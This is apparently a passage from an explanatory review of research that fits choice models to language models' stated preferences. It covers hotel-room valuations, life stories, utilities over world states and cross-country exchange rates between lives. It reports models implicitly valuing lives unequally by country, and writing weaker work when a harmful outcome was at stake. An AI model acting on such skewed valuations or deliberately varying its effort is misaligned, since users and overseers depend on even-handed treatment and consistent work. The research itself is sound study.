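The reported correlations imply roughly these success rates in predicting which life a person picks:

| Prediction based on | Correct |
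|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, immediate answer | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% |
| The same person's choice four weeks earlier | 74% |

The model predicts a person's choices better than another person does, and it can do so without knowing anything about the individual, as long as it knows what most people like and answers consistently. In the average pair, 71% of people pick the same life, so anyone who always named the more popular life would be right 71% of the time. A second person drawn at random would agree with the first only 0.71² + 0.29² = 59% of the time. The measured figure is 61% because some pairs are more one-sided than others.

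Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answers immediately and in 92% after reasoning. Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

To compare trade-offs, they divided the weight of each attribute by the weight of income. Only two attributes had human estimates precise enough for a useful comparison. With the human value set to 100, the reported weights give:

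| Value relative to income | People | GPT-5.4, immediate | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 100 | 145 | 227 |
| Hardship at work | 100 | 69 | 175 |

When the model answered immediately, its values differed from the human values by 45% and 31%. These differences are not statistically significant, but the data are noisy, so this is weak evidence that the model and people agree. Reasoning improved the model's predictions of people's choices but made its trade-offs less like theirs. After reasoning, it valued a longer life, relative to income, more than twice as highly as people did, which is a statistically significant difference.

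The model did better on the 28 basic stories as wholes. People's valuations of these stories explained 84% of the variation in the model's immediate valuations, and the two were on about the same scale.

### Why a matching average isn't enough

Suppose one AI assistant asks before it acts and costs £10 more than another that doesn't ask. People who put a weight of 0.8 on asking and −0.05 on each pound choose it 57% of the time, because its net utility advantage is 0.8 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.3. A language model with weights of 0.4 and −0.01 has the same advantage of 0.3, so it also chooses that assistant 57% of the time. But the people's willingness to pay for asking is £16, and the model's is £40. If the price difference rises to £20, the people choose the assistant that asks 45% of the time and the model chooses it 55% of the time.

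A model can also match the average while being wrong about subgroups. If half of all users are cautious and half are impatient, a model that picks at random reproduces the overall 50–50 split but is wrong about both groups. A model that answers consistently, on the other hand, shows too little disagreement. When Abdel Haq and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 the same question again, its immediate answer was the same about 92% of the time, so a thousand of its answers would look like those of a thousand people with nearly identical tastes.

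The researchers also told the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added the respondent's answers to eight attitude questions. Neither meaningfully improved the results. The study is therefore evidence about the average American, but it gives little reason to trust the model's answers for specific groups such as young parents.

Language models predicted individuals' choices poorly in an earlier test. *Evaluating Local and Cloud-Based Large Language Models for Simulating Consumer Choices* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) used a British survey in which 561 people chose between heating systems, home insulation works and types of contract. Each task had three options. Some versions of the test gave the model a respondent's first five choices and had it predict the sixth. Others gave it the respondent's attitudes, age, income and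 education.

Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 predicted the choices with an average accuracy of at most 48%. Random guessing would give 33%, and always guessing the most popular option would give more. Earlier choices were the most useful information, and longer prompts sometimes made the predictions worse. A mixed logit model predicted the choices better than the language models did. But both language models were already outdated, so the result doesn't show that current ones would fail.

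### From output probabilities to weights

To estimate a model's own preference weights, researchers need to know how often it picks each option. They can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model picks A in 69 of 100 attempts, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

Some models also let researchers read the probabilities directly. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula known as softmax:

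P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / sum over all tokens j of exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the prompt asks for "A" or "B" and these letters score 2.0 and 1.2, the odds of A over B are exp(0.8/τ). At a temperature of 1, A gets 69% of the choices, and at 0.5 it gets 83%. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final letter depends on that reasoning, so researchers have to sample several complete answers.

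Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, point out that this is exactly McFadden's logit, with the scores in place of utilities and the temperature as the spread of the random part. The mathematics is right, but it doesn't show that a model maximises anything. Softmax is also used to choose the next word after "The capital of France is", where the high score for "Paris" isn't a measure of utility. The scores belong to the letters "A" and "B" in a particular prompt, so they can include a tendency to pick "A" whatever it stands for.

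Any set of positive choice probabilities from a single task fits the logit form, because the researcher can use their logarithms as utilities. A utility function can therefore fail to fit a language model's choices only across several tasks, for instance if the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Buchanan and Foster therefore treat coherence as a separate question. They plan to show models pairs of investments with known average returns and risks, then check whether the models avoid clearly worse options and rank the investments consistently. Their 2026 conference slides describe these tests but don't report results.

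### Which hotel room?

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose for a user. The researchers told the models that the user relies on the assistant to make all their decisions, then described two hotel rooms. The rooms varied in price and six other attributes, all taken from a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. The researchers randomly sorted all 480 possible rooms into 240 pairs and fitted a separate logit to the choices of each of three models.

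They used four kinds of prompts. The first gave no information about the user, the second included one or three of the user's past choices, the third described the user as a business traveller or a student, and the fourth combined a description with past choices. With no information about the user, the models' choices implied these amounts in Hong Kong dollars per night. The second number in each cell comes from a repeat in which the two rooms swapped places:

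| Feature | Hotel guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 |
| One floor higher | 22 | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 226 | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 |
| Free smartphone | 164 | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 |
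| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 |

In both orders, all three models' choices implied a lower willingness to pay for the view than the guests' choices did, and a higher one for club access and free cancellation. Other differences were not robust, such as Llama's estimated value for the view, which was over four times GPT-4o's in the first run but only about half of it in the second. The guests' figures describe the customers of one hotel more than ten years ago, so they can't be used to judge whether the models' figures are correct.

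Reusens and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so the random part of utility, unusually, mostly covers choices that a weighted sum of the attributes can't explain.

Judging by the constant for the second option, listing a room first affected Llama's choices in the first run as much as cutting its price by about HK$960. For Gemini, the equivalent price cut was about HK$100. Reusens and colleagues left four smaller models out of the main analysis because their order effects were too strong or their price weights were implausible. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, always picked the first room. The finding that larger models have interpretable weights therefore depends partly on which models remained.

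GPT-5.4 also showed an order effect in the study of life stories. When it answered immediately, the effect was about five times as strong as in people and in the opposite direction.

Paraphrasing the prompt changed Llama's estimates the most, and some of them became negative. It changed GPT-4o's estimates less and Gemini's only a little. Stating prices in US dollars instead of Hong Kong dollars mostly made little difference, as did raising the temperature to 0.7.

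When the researchers dropped the explanation that the club serves breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of club access roughly halved for all three models. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the view's value almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. The researchers warn that hotels could exploit this, which is a reasonable concern. But the new wording also describes a better view, which people might pay more for too, so a fair test would describe the same view in more words.

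Information about the user changed the estimates. The estimated value of club access rose six- to tenfold after three examples in which the user had chosen the more expensive room. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company pays for everything, Gemini's choices implied that club access was worth HK$92,562 a night, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The estimate is inflated because the price hardly mattered. Gemini may have served this user well, but the estimate is useless as an amount of money.

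For the budget-conscious student, Gemini always took the cheaper room, so the weights for the other features couldn't be estimated. Llama and GPT-4o took the cheaper room in more than 95% of cases. A real student might pay slightly more for a room they could cancel.

Repeated runs of one chatbot differ mainly by chance, so they are not equivalent to a sample of respondents. In *How AI Chatbots Choose Medical Solutions*, Yi, He and colleagues (2026) ran a choice experiment 150 times on each of six chatbots and fitted mixed logits. According to their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, Gemini put most weight on diagnostic accuracy and ChatGPT on cost. But a mixed logit is of little use for repeated runs of one chatbot, which is why Reusens and colleagues chose an ordinary logit.

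### Utilities for states of the world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models about much broader choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer, repeating the questions in both orders. To analyse the answers, they used a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

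P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The outcomes have no common attributes, so each gets its own position on the scale.

The more capable models were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

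The most widely discussed results are exchange rates between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

A high exchange rate between two countries could reflect a strong preference between them or a weak response to the number of lives saved. If a is the same for both countries, the rate is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). When a is 0.1, for example, saving 1,000 people instead of 100 adds only 0.23 to utility, so a difference of 0.23 between b₁ and b₂ is enough for an exchange rate of ten.

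### Stable preferences or products of the prompt?

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) supports part of this conclusion. It repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcomes: lives saved (grouped by religion, by country or by animal species) and political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices not used in the estimation. Random answers or constantly changing preferences couldn't produce this result.

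The other reading is that the preferences are largely a product of the question. Mazeika and colleagues told the models to respond with only "A" or "B", so a model couldn't indicate that it valued two lives equally. People faced the same restriction in the Moral Machine. A slight difference in token probabilities then becomes a difference in ranking, even if the model would treat both people alike in any other situation. Averaging over both orders of the options can also hide a lack of preference. If a model always answers "A", each outcome is chosen half the time, as it would be if the model had compared them and found them equal.

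A habit that appears only in choice questions can be just as regular as a preference that guides everything a model does, so accurate predictions can't distinguish the two. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities. They suspect that overlapping training data cause this, but such data could produce either a shared habit or a shared preference.

Varying the prompt is a better test, as long as researchers separate changes that should affect the choice from changes that shouldn't. An assistant should book cheaper rooms for a student than for a business traveller, but swapping the order of the two options shouldn't change which room it books. By this standard, Gemini's hotel choices were much closer to a stable preference than Llama's, so the answer may differ from model to model.

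### Do models act on the preferences they express?

A stable preference should also show up outside the survey. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared two ways of ranking 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care. First they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values matters more. Then they gave the models AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas in which each action supports different values, and ranked the values by how often the models chose actions that supported them. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated test results, but reporting this would halt promising trials for dying patients.

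The two rankings didn't agree. Their rank correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With only 16 values, neither figure differs significantly from zero, so the rankings look unrelated rather than opposed. Both models put privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. Newer models have since replaced these two and may behave differently.

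Chiu and colleagues call the choices in the dilemmas revealed preferences, but the choices had no consequences. In research on people, both rankings would count as stated preferences, one about abstract values and one about concrete cases. The dilemmas also didn't vary the values independently of the story, so privacy may rank first because violating it was an especially bad option in the situations that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote for the study. The choices were more consistent across subjects such as health care and education than the direct answers were across five phrasings, but these two kinds of consistency are hard to compare.

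Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted preferences affect the quality of a model's work. They asked models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate texts from Chinese. In the prompt, each task was a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models then judged the texts without seeing the prompts.

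| Comparison | First version judged better |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first result doesn't differ significantly from 50%, and larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger effects. The second shows that the models could have written better texts and that the judges would have noticed. The last shows that mentioning an outcome in the prompt can affect the quality of the work, at least if the outcome is harmful.

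Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of a motive that affects behaviour elsewhere. This seems right, but the preferences may still affect some conduct. A person can prefer one charity to another and write an equally good essay for either. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferences may therefore matter more when a model has to recommend or decide something, as a travel assistant does when it chooses a room, than when it has to try harder. Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models.

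In other experiments, the choice has consequences. In *Social Priors* (2026), a model receives a prompt to pick one of two tasks and then do it. Some tasks are creative and others tedious. The model can also opt out, unlike in the forced choices between states of the world, and opting out serves as the zero point for utility.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) let models earn coins, so that following a preference could mean earning fewer. Claude Opus 4 sometimes stopped to reflect instead of taking the more productive action. The paper acknowledges the objection that models may have been choosing only between actions that earned more or fewer coins, with no real conflict between coins and content. It argues that all models would then have maximised their coins in every condition, which they didn't. But a model could also fail to maximise because it misjudged which action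 earned more. The paper suggests that future versions tie costs and rewards more clearly to a single behaviour.
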